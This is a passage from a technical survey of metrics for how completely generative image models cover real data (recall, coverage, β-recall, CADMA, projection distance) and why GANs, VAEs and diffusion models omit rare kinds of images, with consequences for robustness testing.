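Naeem and colleagues proposed putting the balls around the real images:

coverage = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[at least one yⱼ lies in B(xᵢ, NND_k(xᵢ))]

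Generated outliers can no longer inflate the balls. In the same experiment with added StyleGAN outliers, this score rose by less than 2%.

One can also calculate what a perfect generator should score. Take one real image and rank all the others, real and generated, by their distance from it. The image is uncovered exactly when its k nearest neighbours are all real. If both samples come from the same distribution, every ordering is equally likely, so the expected score is

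1 − [(N−1)(N−2)···(N−k)] / [(M+N−1)(M+N−2)···(M+N−k)]

If the generator is perfect and the real and generated samples are equally large, each near neighbour is real with probability close to one half, so the expected score approaches 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, which gives an expected score of about 0.969. The formula does not depend on the distribution of the data or the number of features.

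The same argument extends to a generator that makes some group of images at only a fraction r of its real rate. Each near neighbour is then real with probability 1/(1 + r), so the group's expected coverage is 1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵏ. At k = 5, this gives 0.87 if the generator makes the group half as often as it should, 0.38 at a tenth, and 0.05 at a hundredth, the rate for the barred sevens above. A very rare group therefore scores almost the same as a missing one, whose expected coverage is 0.

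### A worked example

Let each image have a single feature. The real images are at 0, 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 13, and the generated ones at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 7. The generator reproduces the left-hand group, misses the right-hand group, and has made one bad image in between. With k = 2, recall uses these balls:

| Generated point | Distance to second-nearest generated point | Ball | Real points inside |
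|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −1.5 to 2.5 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 1, 2 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 to 4.5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 1.5 to 12.5 | 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 |

Only the real point at 13 lies outside every ball, so recall is 7/8. Deleting the bad image at 7 lowers recall to 4/8, so the generator scores better with the defect than without it.

For the coverage metric, the balls around 0 and 3 have radius 2, and those around 1 and 2 have radius 1. Each of these four balls contains a generated point. None of the balls in the right-hand group does, because the one that reaches furthest left runs from 8 to 12 and misses the generated point at 7. The coverage score is therefore 4/8, the share of the real data that the generator reproduces. With so few points, even a perfect generator has an expected score of only 0.62.

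Duan and colleagues chose their generator by density as well as coverage. Density measures image quality. It counts how many of the balls around real points each generated point falls in, adds up the counts and divides by kM. Here the counts are 2, 4, 2 and 0, so density is 8/8 = 1. This equals the expected score of a perfect generator, even though this generator misses half the data.

### Dropped digits and the meaning of "covered"

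Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2022), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, wanted a score that also depends on how often the generator makes each kind of image. They define the β-support of the generated distribution as the smallest region that contains a share β of it. The β-recall is the probability that a real image falls inside this region:

R_β = P(X_r ∈ S_g^β)

A perfect generator has R_β = β at every β. The integrated β-recall, 1 − 2∫|R_β − β|dβ, measures how close a generator comes to this. At β = 1, β-recall is the same as ordinary recall.

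To estimate it, they first train a network that maps the real data into a sphere. They then keep the fraction β of generated points closest to the average generated point, and count a real point as covered if at least one kept point is no farther from it than its k-th nearest real neighbour. In the worked example, β = 0.75 removes the bad image at 7, and the other three generated points cover 4/8 of the real points. At β = 1, this estimate amounts to the coverage metric in a different feature space.

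They tested integrated β-recall on a generator of handwritten digits, starting from 1,000 images of each digit and replacing a growing share of the digits 1 to 9 with zeros. Standard recall did not change until only zeros remained, whereas integrated β-recall fell as more digits were replaced. Naeem and colleagues had found a similar pattern with real digit images. Recall did not reflect the loss of variety until more than 90% of the images were zeros, while the coverage metric fell gradually.

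Both groups treat this as a flaw in recall. But standard recall is meant to measure what the generator can produce at all, including a three that appears only once in a thousand images. The high score is therefore right for a verifier that checks every latent code, while the declining scores are more informative for a tester who samples at random. The oversized balls in the worked example, however, cause an error in both cases, because the generator cannot produce the points at 10, 11 and 12.

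### Fewer images, higher recall

The same error shows up in medical images. In *M3-Score*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) trained a diffusion model on brain scans and compared 500 of its images with 500 real ones from different patients. When they removed generated images in stages, up to 80% of them, recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308. With fewer generated images, the gaps between them widen, so the balls grow and contain more real scans. Recall rose with the share removed at all twelve layers of the feature network that they tried.

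The coverage metric fell from 0.384 to 0.152 in the same experiment. The paper presents this as the correct response to mode dropping, but the images were removed at random, which thins out every kind of image equally and does not change what the generator can make. The fall reflects the smaller sample, so the original 0.384 would probably have been higher with more images. Still, a held-out set of 500 real scans scored 0.970, almost exactly the value that the formula predicts, so sample size alone does not explain the generator's low score.

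Another of their experiments shows how easily the coverage metric rises. When they replaced 50 of the 500 generated images with near-copies of real scans, the score rose from 0.384 to 0.674. The new set covered 145 more real scans, or about three for each copy.

*CADMA* (2026) objects that one generated image can cover any number of real ones, so it matches images one to one. It links each real image to every generated image inside the real image's ball, then keeps as many links as possible without leaving any image with more than one. The score is the number of links kept divided by N. No ball's radius may exceed the average radius, which prevents isolated real images from having huge balls.

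In the worked example, the four real points on the left have only three generated points to share, so the paired score is 3/8. (The method requires equal numbers of real and generated images, so the exact value is only an illustration.) *CADMA* also reports a "mode dropping" score, which is the coverage metric minus the paired score, here 4/8 − 3/8 = 1/8. It measures shortages only among real images that have some generated neighbour. Real images with none lower the paired score instead, so the entire right-hand group adds nothing to the mode dropping score. A tester who looked only at that score would miss the worst omission.

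*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025), by Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, proposes a related metric called Clipped Coverage. As *CADMA* describes it, this variant of the coverage metric calibrates each image's contribution so that the score falls linearly as a generator gets worse. *CADMA* compared it with its own score and older ones by moving samples step by step from most groups into a single one. The table gives each score's average distance from the straight line that *CADMA* treats as ideal. The last column also includes two tests in which outliers replaced good samples.

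| Metric | Seven artificial groups | Ten CIFAR-10 classes | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour recall | 0.206 | 0.252 | 0.213 |
| Coverage metric | 0.204 | 0.239 | 0.209 |
| β-recall | 0.230 | 0.368 | 0.355 |
| Clipped Coverage | 0.025 | 0.051 | 0.035 |
| CADMA | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.027 |

The two new scores clearly follow the line better, but the line assumes that a class which appears half as often as it should is half covered. That assumption suits someone who wants the generated data to replace real data. For a search that can reach rare outputs, the class is fully covered until no examples of it remain.

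*CADMA* can also list the images behind its score, which is more useful to a tester than the score. Among 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from a StyleGAN successor, it found no match for some real photographs of old-style aircraft and roosters. Bat-like aircraft and ostrich-like birds appeared, but too rarely. Even with this list, testers can't be sure whether the generator is unable to produce a missing image or produces it only rarely, since more samples might include a match.

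### How the metrics fare on simple tests

Each new metric is published with tests that it passes. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, collected these tests, added some of their own, and ran all of them on six pairs of metrics. They used artificial data, so the right answer was known, and fixed the pass criteria in code. The table shows a selection of the results for four of the variety metrics. Probabilistic recall is a 2023 variant designed to be less sensitive to outliers.

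| Test | Recall | Coverage metric | Integrated β-recall | Probabilistic recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine of ten groups vanish one after another | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Nine of ten groups shrink together | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Groups missing at first, invented ones later | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| One broad group in place of two separate ones | fail | fail | fail | fail |
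| A large difference in one feature among many | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Score settles once samples exceed 1,000 | fail | fail | fail | fail |

Recall, the coverage metric and integrated β-recall each passed five of the 14 tests of whether a metric measures what it is supposed to measure, and probabilistic recall passed seven. The failures of β-recall are striking because Alaa and colleagues had reported that it does detect dropped digits, and van Breugel and van der Schaar co-wrote both papers. The earlier test used digit images and the later one used artificial groups, so success on one dataset is weak evidence about another. Rankings also differ between sets of tests. Probabilistic recall did best here but had an average error of 0.174 in *CADMA*'s tests, much worse than the two newest scores.

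The metrics' failure to detect a difference in one feature among many is probably the most relevant for worst-case search. Most of the metrics add up squared differences over all features, so a large difference in one feature gets lost among small random differences in the rest. A barred seven is like a plain seven in nearly every respect, and a photograph of a familiar road with one unfamiliar object on it is similarly close to a photograph of the road without the object.

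Räisä and colleagues argue that their results on artificial data are relevant to images because a metric that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on complicated data. They accept that an imperfect metric can be useful, but conclude that none of those they tested can be used to judge whether a generator is good, as opposed to which of several generators is better. A tester who has found no failures needs to know how much this particular generator leaves out, which is a judgment of the first kind.

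### Features, sample size and k

The choice of feature network can greatly change a coverage score. Naeem and colleagues evaluated a generator of spoken digits after converting its outputs into images of sound frequencies. The coverage metric was 0.020 with features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs and 0.653 with features from an untrained network with random weights. They consider the higher score more sensible because the samples included a variety of digits. They judged this by listening, and it is hard to see how one would choose between the two scores without doing so.

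Training the feature network on images similar to those being evaluated seems to help, but isn't guaranteed to. Using features from a network trained on medical scans, Nishankar and colleagues could tell real brain scans from generated ones fairly well, scoring 0.819 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With standard ImageNet features, they scored 0.555. But they also cite an earlier comparison of sixteen generators in which ImageNet features matched experts' rankings better than features from medical networks did.

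The choice of k determines the smallest gap that a metric can detect. In a sample of 500 real images, a kind that makes up 1% of the data has about five examples. With k = 5, the ball around each of them has to extend beyond its own kind to reach a fifth neighbour, and an ordinary generated image may then fall inside. *CADMA* uses k = 70, so it relies on the cap on the radius to keep this from happening to kinds with 70 or fewer real examples. But with a small k, the balls are so tight that even a perfect generator leaves many real images uncovered, one in four at k = 2.

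In *Establishing a Unified Evaluation Framework for Human Motion Generation*, Ismail-Fawaz, Devanne and colleagues (2024) suggest splitting the real data in two and scoring one half against the other. This gives a reference value for the same features and the same k, and it also accounts for sample size if the samples are equally large. A generator that scores 0.80 where real data score 0.97 is missing some of the real data. But if the feature network can't detect the bar on a seven, the comparison won't reveal the problem. The two halves of the real data would still match well, and so would the output of a generator that never draws the bar.

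### Projection distance

All the scores so far depend on which images were sampled from the generator. The projection distance, min over z in Z of d(G(z), x), measures how close the generator can get to an image x, so it resembles a worst-case search more than the other scores do. The distance d can be measured in pixels, as before, or in features. A barred seven that the generator draws once in ten million images still has a small projection distance, so this measure can tell rare inputs from unreachable ones, which sampling cannot do.

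Inversion estimates the distance for a real image x that was not used in training. It starts from a code z, either random or produced by an encoder, and adjusts z by gradient descent until G(z) stops getting closer to x. Repeating this for many images gives a recall curve, which plots the share of images with a distance of at most r against r. Katz and colleagues report such a curve for their aircraft generator.

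An optimiser that gets stuck, as in the experiment by Bau and colleagues, can only make the reported distance too large. With a tolerance of 5, an image with a reported distance of 3 is therefore certainly covered, while one with a reported distance of 8 may or may not be. The share of images found within the tolerance is thus a lower bound on the share of the sample that is covered. Nearest-neighbour recall is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, and in the worked example it was far too high.

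Showing that a generator cannot produce an image requires a lower bound on the image's projection distance. Suppose moving a code by a distance δ never changes the output by more than Lδ, for some known constant L. If a grid over Z places every code within δ of a grid point, the true projection distance is at least the smallest distance between the image and any output on the grid, minus Lδ. With two latent numbers, a grid with 100 values for each requires 10,000 generated images, but with 100 latent numbers, even ten values for each would require 10¹⁰⁰.

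Inverting images that the generator made itself measures how good the optimiser is, because their true distance is zero. If the measured distances are around 1 for these images and around 8 for real ones, optimiser failure is a less likely explanation for the larger distances, though real images may simply be harder to fit.

### Averages and worst cases

The nearest-neighbour scores are averages over real images, with each image counting equally whether or not the tested model gets it right, but a worst-case claim can fail because of a single small region. Suppose a classifier misreads every barred seven and reads all other sevens correctly, and barred sevens are again 1% of the total. Generator A can't draw a fifth of the plain sevens but draws barred ones at their proper rate. Generator B draws all the plain sevens but no barred ones. With k = 5, the coverage metric would be about 0.78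 for A and 0.96 for B. A search would soon find the failure in A's outputs but never in B's, so a tester using B would report that the classifier is robust and cite a nearly perfect coverage score as support.

The largest projection distance in the sample would fit the worst-case claim better than the average, since a single badly reproduced image would be enough to reveal a problem. But it covers only the real images in the sample. A kind of image that occurs once in 100,000 will be missing from about 90% of samples of 10,000, leaving the tester with no image of that kind to invert.

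## Why generators leave things out, and what has been found missing

GANs, VAEs and diffusion models tend to leave out different things, so knowing how a generator was trained helps when a sample of real images can't reveal its gaps.

### What an omission costs a GAN

GANs have the longest record of omissions, and part of the explanation lies in their loss. A common way to compare two distributions A and B is the KL divergence:

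KL(A ‖ B) = Σ A(x) log(A(x)/B(x))

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions depends on their order. Let P be the distribution of real data and Q that of generated data. KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite if the generator never makes something that occurs in real data, and KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite if it makes something that never occurs there. Li and Malik explain that, if the discriminator is perfect, the GAN loss that most people use amounts to minimising KL(Q ‖ P) minus a bounded quantity. Under the same assumption, the original GAN loss minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares P and Q with their average and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69.

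Suppose again that 1% of real sevens are barred. The three measures then give these penalties:

| What the generator does wrong | KL(P ‖ Q) | KL(Q ‖ P) | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no barred sevens | infinite | 0.010 | 0.0035 |
| Makes them at a hundredth of the real rate | 0.036 | 0.009 | 0.0032 |
| Makes 1% malformed images, unlike any real one | 0.010 | infinite | 0.0035 |

The commonly used GAN loss penalizes a generator extremely heavily for malformed images but hardly at all for leaving out every seven with a bar through it. If the generator can't yet draw something well, it therefore minimizes its loss by not drawing it at all.

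These figures describe an idealised loss. Li and Malik point out that, against a finite set of training images, the Jensen-Shannon divergence of any continuous generator is exactly log 2, however good or bad it is, and KL(Q ‖ P) is undefined. So the table shows a tendency, but it can't be used to predict what a particular GAN will leave out.

### What a limited discriminator can detect

A real discriminator is also far from perfect. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, asked what a discriminator with p parameters can detect. In its simplest form, their measure is the largest difference in average score that any such discriminator D can produce:

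d(P, Q) = max over D of |E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))]|

Suppose a generator can make only m images, picked at random from the real distribution. For any single discriminator, the average score over these m images will be close to the average over all real images, just as an opinion poll comes close to the views of a whole country. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out the rest of the proof, which replaces the infinitely many discriminators with a finite list that comes close to all of them, then chooses m large enough for the two averages to be close for every discriminator on the list at once. The list grows exponentially with p, but the chance of a large difference for any one discriminator shrinks exponentially with m, so an m of roughly p log p/ε² is enough to bring every difference below ε.

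No discriminator of that size can then distinguish the m images from the full distribution by more than ε. More training images don't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's size. Arora and colleagues add that human vision may have a similar limit, in which case the samples could look realistic to people even though the GAN hasn't learned the distribution.

With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is already 100 million, so the theorem's generator would miss only extremely rare kinds. A random collection of 100 million real sevens would include about a million barred ones. A simpler bound is more worrying for a worst-case search. If scores run from 0 to 1, leaving out a kind that makes up 1% of the data can change the average score by at most 0.01, however large the discriminator is. Training that stops when the average scores differ by 0.01 may therefore have lost that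 kind completely.

*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that for suitable sets of discriminators the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and argues that several GAN methods already use such sets and still generalise. The two results are compatible because training in practice makes the distance small but not zero.

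### Why a continuous generator has to choose

Most generators are continuous, so a small enough change to z changes the image as little as one likes. Their latent spaces are usually connected, so one can move from any code to any other without leaving the space. A continuous function maps a connected space to a connected set, so the search set S is also connected. Real data may instead form separate pieces. For example, no real photograph is halfway between a cat and a lorry.

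If one code gives a cat and another gives a lorry, the image must change gradually along the line between them, passing through images that are neither. The generator must therefore either miss one of the two kinds or have invalid outputs in S.

The share of invalid outputs depends on how abruptly G can change. Suppose z is a single Gaussian number, the image moves at most L per unit of z, and the two clusters are a distance g apart. The gap then takes up an interval of z at least g/L long. If g/L is 0.1 and the clusters are equally common, the gap lies at the centre of the Gaussian and about 4% of outputs are invalid. If one cluster makes up only 1% of the data, the gap lies far out in the tail and about 0.3% are invalid.

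The choice between the two errors depends on the loss. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is lower if the generator keeps the 1% cluster and makes 0.3% invalid images than if it drops the cluster. KL(Q ‖ P) is lower if it drops the cluster, because that adds only 0.01, while the impossible images make the divergence infinite. A GAN with the usual loss is thus most likely to lose small, isolated clusters, which a tester is also least likely to notice.

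*On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses* (2019) gives theoretical and empirical evidence that this kind of mismatch matters for defences that use a generator to move each input back onto the data manifold before classifying it. VAEs and diffusion models are usually continuous too, so the same choice applies to them.

One way around this is to give the generator the class label as a separate input, so that S can have one piece per class, although clusters within a class may still be apart. Discrete latent variables can also break S into pieces. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) describes an image generator that takes 32 random picks from a codebook of 64 entries, along with Gaussian noise. Deng, Li and colleagues borrowed the random picks from StyleGAN and found that they improved FID from 8.86 to 8.46, but didn't test whether they recover missing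 clusters.

### Omission on purpose

Some training methods leave images out deliberately. Balaji, Chellappa and Feizi (2020), in *Robust Optimal Transport with Applications in Generative Modeling and Domain Adaptation*, wanted GANs that ignore junk in their training data. Their method gives each training image x a weight W(x), with an average of 1, and lowers the weights of images that are hard to generate, within the limit

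E[(W(x) − 1)²] ≤ 2ρ

When they mixed handwritten digits into CIFAR-10, an ordinary GAN drew both, while theirs drew only the photographs.

The limit lets the method ignore up to 2ρ/(1 + 2ρ) of the data, or 37.5% at ρ = 0.3, because setting the weights of a share m of the images to zero and raising the others equally gives an average squared change of m/(1 − m). Balaji and colleagues also trained with ρ = 0.3 on clean CIFAR-10 and got an FID of 21.57, against 21.73 for the ordinary GAN. They take this to suggest that the generator dropped no modes. But FID barely changes when a small part of the data is missing, so the generator could still have left out unusual photographs, which are hard to generate for the same reasons as junk.

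### Counting distinct images with the birthday paradox

None of this theory establishes how much variety real GANs lack. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) used the birthday paradox to estimate it. Among 23 people, two will probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible birthdays. Similarly, if a generator makes N different images, all equally likely, a batch of about √N will probably contain a duplicate.

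Exact duplicates never occur in practice, so they looked for pairs that a person would call the same. They drew a batch of s images, used a program to find the 20 most similar pairs, and checked those pairs by eye. They then repeated this with new batches. If duplicates turn up in about half of the batches, the generator makes around s² distinct images.

They tested GANs trained on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. For DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, a sample of 400 faces was enough to find duplicates, which suggests that it produces fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces. A mixture of three DCGANs, a design from the paper by Arora and colleagues, did no better. Adversarially Learned Inference (ALI), which trains an encoder alongside the generator, needed 1,000 faces, which suggests about a million distinct faces. The duplicated faces did not closely resemble any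 training photograph, so the GANs were not simply copying.

"Do GANs Actually Learn the Distribution? An Empirical Study" tested a Stacked GAN, then the best generator for CIFAR-10, on one class of images at a time. It took 500 images to find a duplicate among aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships, but only 50 among cars or frogs. By the birthday paradox, that suggests the GAN could produce about 2,500 distinct frogs (50 squared), fewer than the 6,000 photographs of frogs in CIFAR-10.

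Arora and Zhang also found some support for the theory about discriminator size. They trained DCGANs with larger and larger discriminators and left everything else unchanged. The estimated number of distinct faces rose almost in proportion to discriminator size, then levelled off. They call this a crude first test.

The test's weak point is the assumption that all images are equally likely. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) notes that the birthday theorem requires this assumption, although Arora and Zhang claim that the test also works for very uneven distributions. They concede that a generator that makes one image 10% of the time will fail the test at once, however varied the rest of its output is, and they consider such unevenness a failure in itself.

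A GAN can often produce duplicates in random samples and still give a worst-case search an unlimited set of faces. Suppose that a tenth of its output comes from a pool of about 1,150 faces and the rest never repeats. A batch of 400 would still contain a duplicate half the time, just as for DCGAN. The test measures how repetitive random samples are, so it is a good guide to what random sampling will miss. It can't show what a gradient search or a verifier could reach, or which faces are missing.

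### People, cars and fences

Bau and colleagues measured which kinds of object GANs leave out. They used three GANs from 2017 to 2019 and LSUN, a large collection of photographs of scenes such as churches and bedrooms. For each type of scene, they ran 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images through a segmentation network, which assigns every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object. They then compared the average area of each kind of object in the real and generated images to find what the generator makes too little of.

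Progressive GAN's church images had too few pixels of people, cars and fences. Its bedroom images lacked people, cushions, carpets and lamps, and its kitchen images had too few chairs and stove exhausts. StyleGAN's bedroom images had about the right amount of bed, curtain and cushion, but still too few doors, wardrobes and people.

Bau and colleagues summarised the differences in one number by applying the FID formula to object areas instead of image features. They also compared two samples of real bedrooms, which shows how much of the score is sampling noise.

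| Compared with real bedrooms | Distance |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Another sample of real bedrooms | 5.57 |

Even the best of the three generators was four times as far from the real photographs as those photographs were from each other. But StyleGAN was a large improvement over WGAN-GP.

Too few pixels of people could mean that the generator never draws people, draws them rarely, or draws them small. The segmentation network might also fail to recognise badly drawn people. So the researchers took real photographs containing the missing objects and used the inversion method described earlier to search for the closest image that the generator's later layers could produce.

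The closest match to a photograph of a person in front of a church left out the person and showed more of the scene instead, with no smudge or distorted figure. The parallel lines of a fence disappeared in the same way. Some architectural styles were also lost, even where the building kept its overall shape. Given a photograph of a dining table with a white cloth, the bedroom generator returned something like a bed with a white sheet.

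Because the later layers can produce everything that the whole generator can, the generator probably could not produce these objects, at least as they appeared in those photographs. A tester who searched its outputs for failures of a building classifier would never try a church with a crowd of tourists in front. The samples would not make the tester suspicious either, since a picture of a church without people is normal.

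Bau and colleagues observe that the generator left out people even though people are more common in the church photographs than some objects it did draw, such as fountains, so rarity in the training data doesn't explain the pattern. They leave the reason open, but the asymmetry of the GAN loss is a plausible one. A human figure is hard to draw and the discriminator can easily detect a bad one, while the loss penalizes leaving the figure out only slightly.

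### VAEs lose detail instead of whole kinds

A VAE approximately maximises the likelihood of its training data, which is the product of the densities it assigns to the training images. If it gives one image a density near zero, the whole product falls towards zero. This corresponds to KL(P ‖ Q) in the table above, where the penalty for a complete omission is infinite. Li and Malik conclude that maximum likelihood effectively prevents mode dropping and guarantees full recall.

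That guarantee covers only the training images, and it rules out zero density but not low density. Generating barred sevens at a hundredth of their real rate lowers the VAE's average log-likelihood by only 0.036 per image, and drawing ordinary sevens slightly more sharply could easily outweigh that. Maximum likelihood therefore tends to make inputs rare that would otherwise be unreachable.

Moreover, a VAE can assign density to an image that its decoder never draws. The standard model adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the decoder's output G(z), which gives every possible image some density. A search normally uses G(z) without the noise. If the decoder leaves out a detail, the cost for an image that has the detail is

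e/(2σ²)

where e is the squared pixel error. The code z could record the detail, but that has a cost as well. If a share q of the images have it, recording it adds roughly log(1/q) to the KL term for each of them. The detail is only worth drawing if e/(2σ²) is larger than that.

If σ² is 1 (a plain squared-error loss) and a bar turns eight black pixels white, then e is 8 and omitting the bar adds 4 to the loss. If 10% of sevens are barred, log(1/q) is 2.3, so the VAE does better to draw the bar. At 1%, log(1/q) is 4.6, so it does better to leave the bar out. This assumes that the VAE balances the two penalties perfectly, but it shows how a model can assign density to every training image and still fail to draw small, rare details.

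The decoder blurs details that the code doesn't record, because it minimises squared error by drawing the average of all the images that fit the code. When Arora and Zhang tried the birthday test on a VAE trained on CelebA, they had to give up because the hair, eyes and mouths were too blurred for people to tell whether two faces were the same. In a search, whether a blurred version of a real face counts as covering it depends on the tolerance.

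Sampling can also miss images when the encoder's codes don't match the prior. The KL term pulls the codes of real images towards the prior but doesn't force them to match it. If the encoder gives an unusual image a value of 4 in some coordinate, a draw from a standard Gaussian prior will be at least that large only about three times in 100,000. The decoder might reproduce the image well, but a search that samples from the prior would almost never find it. Starting the search from the encoder's code for a similar real image could make it easy to find.

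Restricting the search to a bounded latent region excludes such images. The unusual image with a coordinate of 4 lies outside the ten-dimensional box that Stutz and colleagues searched. If codes follow a standard Gaussian, about 37% of them also lie outside it.

### Diffusion models and the claim of full coverage

Diffusion models have a reputation for covering almost all of their training data, and their loss gives some reason to expect this. The network learns to predict the noise in corrupted versions of every training image, so training doesn't rely on a discriminator detecting that something is missing. The standard loss is a reweighted bound on the likelihood, so the argument about maximum likelihood roughly carries over, including the small penalty for generating a rare kind of image too rarely.

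Latent diffusion models are also limited by their decoder. Deng and colleagues' generator, like many diffusion models, uses a VAE decoder to turn 4,096 numbers into the 196,608 pixel values of a 256 × 256 colour image. The decoder may be unable to reproduce small lettering or a distant face.

### Guidance removes ambiguous images

Most image generators of this kind use classifier-free guidance, which makes outputs more typical of the requested class. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the class label c and once without it. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

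guided prediction = ε(x) + α(ε(x, c) − ε(x))

At α = 1 there is no guidance. If one could apply the same rule directly to finished images, the generator would produce them in proportion to

p(x | c) · p(c | x)^(α−1)

The last factor is the probability that an image belongs to class c, raised to a power, so images that could belong to another class become rarer. Suppose this probability is 0.99 for a plain seven and 0.5 for a barred one. At α = 3, barred sevens would fall from 1% of the output to about 0.26%. Real samplers follow the formula only loosely because they apply the rule to noisy images at every step.

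Guidance is a particularly bad filter for a worst-case search because it favours images whose class is obvious, and a classifier is most likely to fail on ambiguous ones. Truncation instead favours images near the average. A tester who turns guidance up to get cleaner test images will probably find fewer failures for that reason alone.

Deng and colleagues build guidance into training instead. Their generator is not a diffusion model but a related type that needs only one pass through the network. Training moves each generated image towards nearby real ones and away from other generated ones. With guidance, the target distribution for a class becomes

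α p(x | c) − (α − 1) p(x)

A distribution can't be negative, so the generator should in theory produce nothing wherever this expression falls below zero. At α = 2, with 1,000 equally common classes, the expression is negative only for images with less than a 0.05% chance of belonging to the class, so guidance in this form would remove mislabelled photographs more than unusual ones.

In their experiments, more guidance raised the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier can label the images with confidence, but beyond a certain point it made FID worse. They also measured how similar generated images are to their nearest training photographs, on a scale where 1 means identical. For SiT, a model closely related to diffusion models, the average rose from 0.845 without guidance to 0.870 at α = 1.5. The increase is consistent with a loss of variety, but better image quality could also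 cause it.

The best guidance setting depends on the metric. Their own large model had its best FID without guidance, but a similar score based on features from another network improved from 143.4 to 96.5 at α = 2. An engineer who tunes guidance by the second score would choose a stronger setting and probably lose some variety.

### Recall on ImageNet

Deng and colleagues also collected published precision and recall scores for ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels and added scores for their own models, which they call drifting models.

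| Generator | Type | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep | GAN | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.30 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| DiT-XL/2 | diffusion | 2.27 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| SiT-XL/2 | flow, related to diffusion | 2.06 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Drifting, latent B/2 | one-step | 1.75 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Drifting, latent L/2 | one-step | 1.54 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Drifting, pixel B/16 | one-step | 1.76 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
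| Drifting, pixel L/16 | one-step | 1.61 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

BigGAN-deep, a GAN from 2018, has the highest precision and by far the lowest recall, as one would expect if GANs favour realism over variety. But StyleGAN-XL's recall is within a few points of the diffusion models', so model family alone is a poor guide to coverage. A better FID doesn't guarantee better recall either, since the large pixel model has a better FID than the smaller latent one (1.61 versus 1.75) but lower recall (0.58 versus 0.62).

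The recall values for DiT-XL/2 and SiT-XL/2 probably understate what those models can produce. The paper's FIDs for both models come from runs with two network evaluations per step, which usually means guidance was used, and the recall values most likely come from the same setting.

Even a perfect generator can have a recall well below 1, as in the Gaussian experiment by Naeem and colleagues, so the best model's recall of 0.62 doesn't mean that it misses 38% of real images. Deng and colleagues don't report how real ImageNet photographs score against other real ones. If that figure were 0.70, say, a recall of 0.62 would be close to the best possible score. Recall can also overstate how much a model covers, because isolated generated images can raise it.

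Such a score also can't reveal much about rare images. The 50,000 generated images come to about 50 for each of the 1,000 classes, so a kind of image that makes up 1% of its class should appear, on average, once in every two such sets, and its absence from one set doesn't show that the generator leaves it out. ImageNet's classes are also roughly equal in size, so the table is weak evidence about generators trained on data in which some classes are rare.

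Deng and colleagues also argue that their method has good coverage. On simple two-dimensional data with two clusters, it reached both even when the generator started out stuck on one, because the other cluster kept attracting samples. On ImageNet, however, that attraction depends on distances in the feature space of a separate network, and they couldn't get the method to work without one. If such a network gave barred and plain sevens the same features, the method would not push a generator that makes only plain sevens to add barred ones.

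The other argument is that the model doesn't memorise. Its images have an average similarity of 0.850 to their nearest training photographs, compared with 0.890 for real photographs that the model never saw. This is good evidence against copying, but a generator can avoid copying and still leave things out, as the GANs in the birthday test did. To detect omissions, one would have to start from each real photograph and look for the nearest generated image.

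### Training a classifier on generated images

Another way to look for omissions is to train a classifier only on generated images, each labelled with the requested class, and test it on real ones. It is compared with a second classifier of the same design, trained on the same number of real images. If the generator never draws barred sevens, the first classifier cannot learn them and may misclassify real ones. This test doesn't need balls, neighbour counts or a separate feature network.

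A gap in accuracy can also come from training on malformed images or images of the wrong class, even if the generator omits nothing. Like the coverage scores, accuracy is an average. If sevens are a tenth of all digits and 1% of them are barred, misreading every barred seven lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

The individual mistakes are more useful than the total. Real images that the second classifier gets right and the first gets wrong may well belong to kinds that the generator omits or makes badly, and a tester can look at them one by one. The list won't be complete, because a classifier that has seen only plain sevens may still read some barred ones correctly.

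## From "no failure found" to "robust": where the inference breaks

Suppose a tester has searched a generator's outputs at length and found no failures. To conclude that the tested model f is robust, the tester needs three premises:

1. The search found no failure in the search set S.
2. The search was thorough, so it would have found a failure if S contained one.
3. S contains the true input set X, the real inputs that the claim is about.

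If all three premises hold, f makes no errors on X. The search itself establishes the first. A verifier that covers every permitted latent code can prove the second, whereas a search that tries random changes to a code can only make it likely. Neither method can establish the third, because both cover only images that G makes.

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) explicitly requires the third premise for learned sets of variations on a single image. Its "necessary subset property" means that the set includes the altered versions of the image that occur in the data. The paper proves that a conditional VAE, which receives the original image as an extra input, has this property to within a small error if it is trained well enough. According to *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022), "well enough" means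 a low loss over the whole population of images. But that loss is an average, so it can be low even if the model reproduces some rare kind of weather badly.

### What the search set lacks and what it adds

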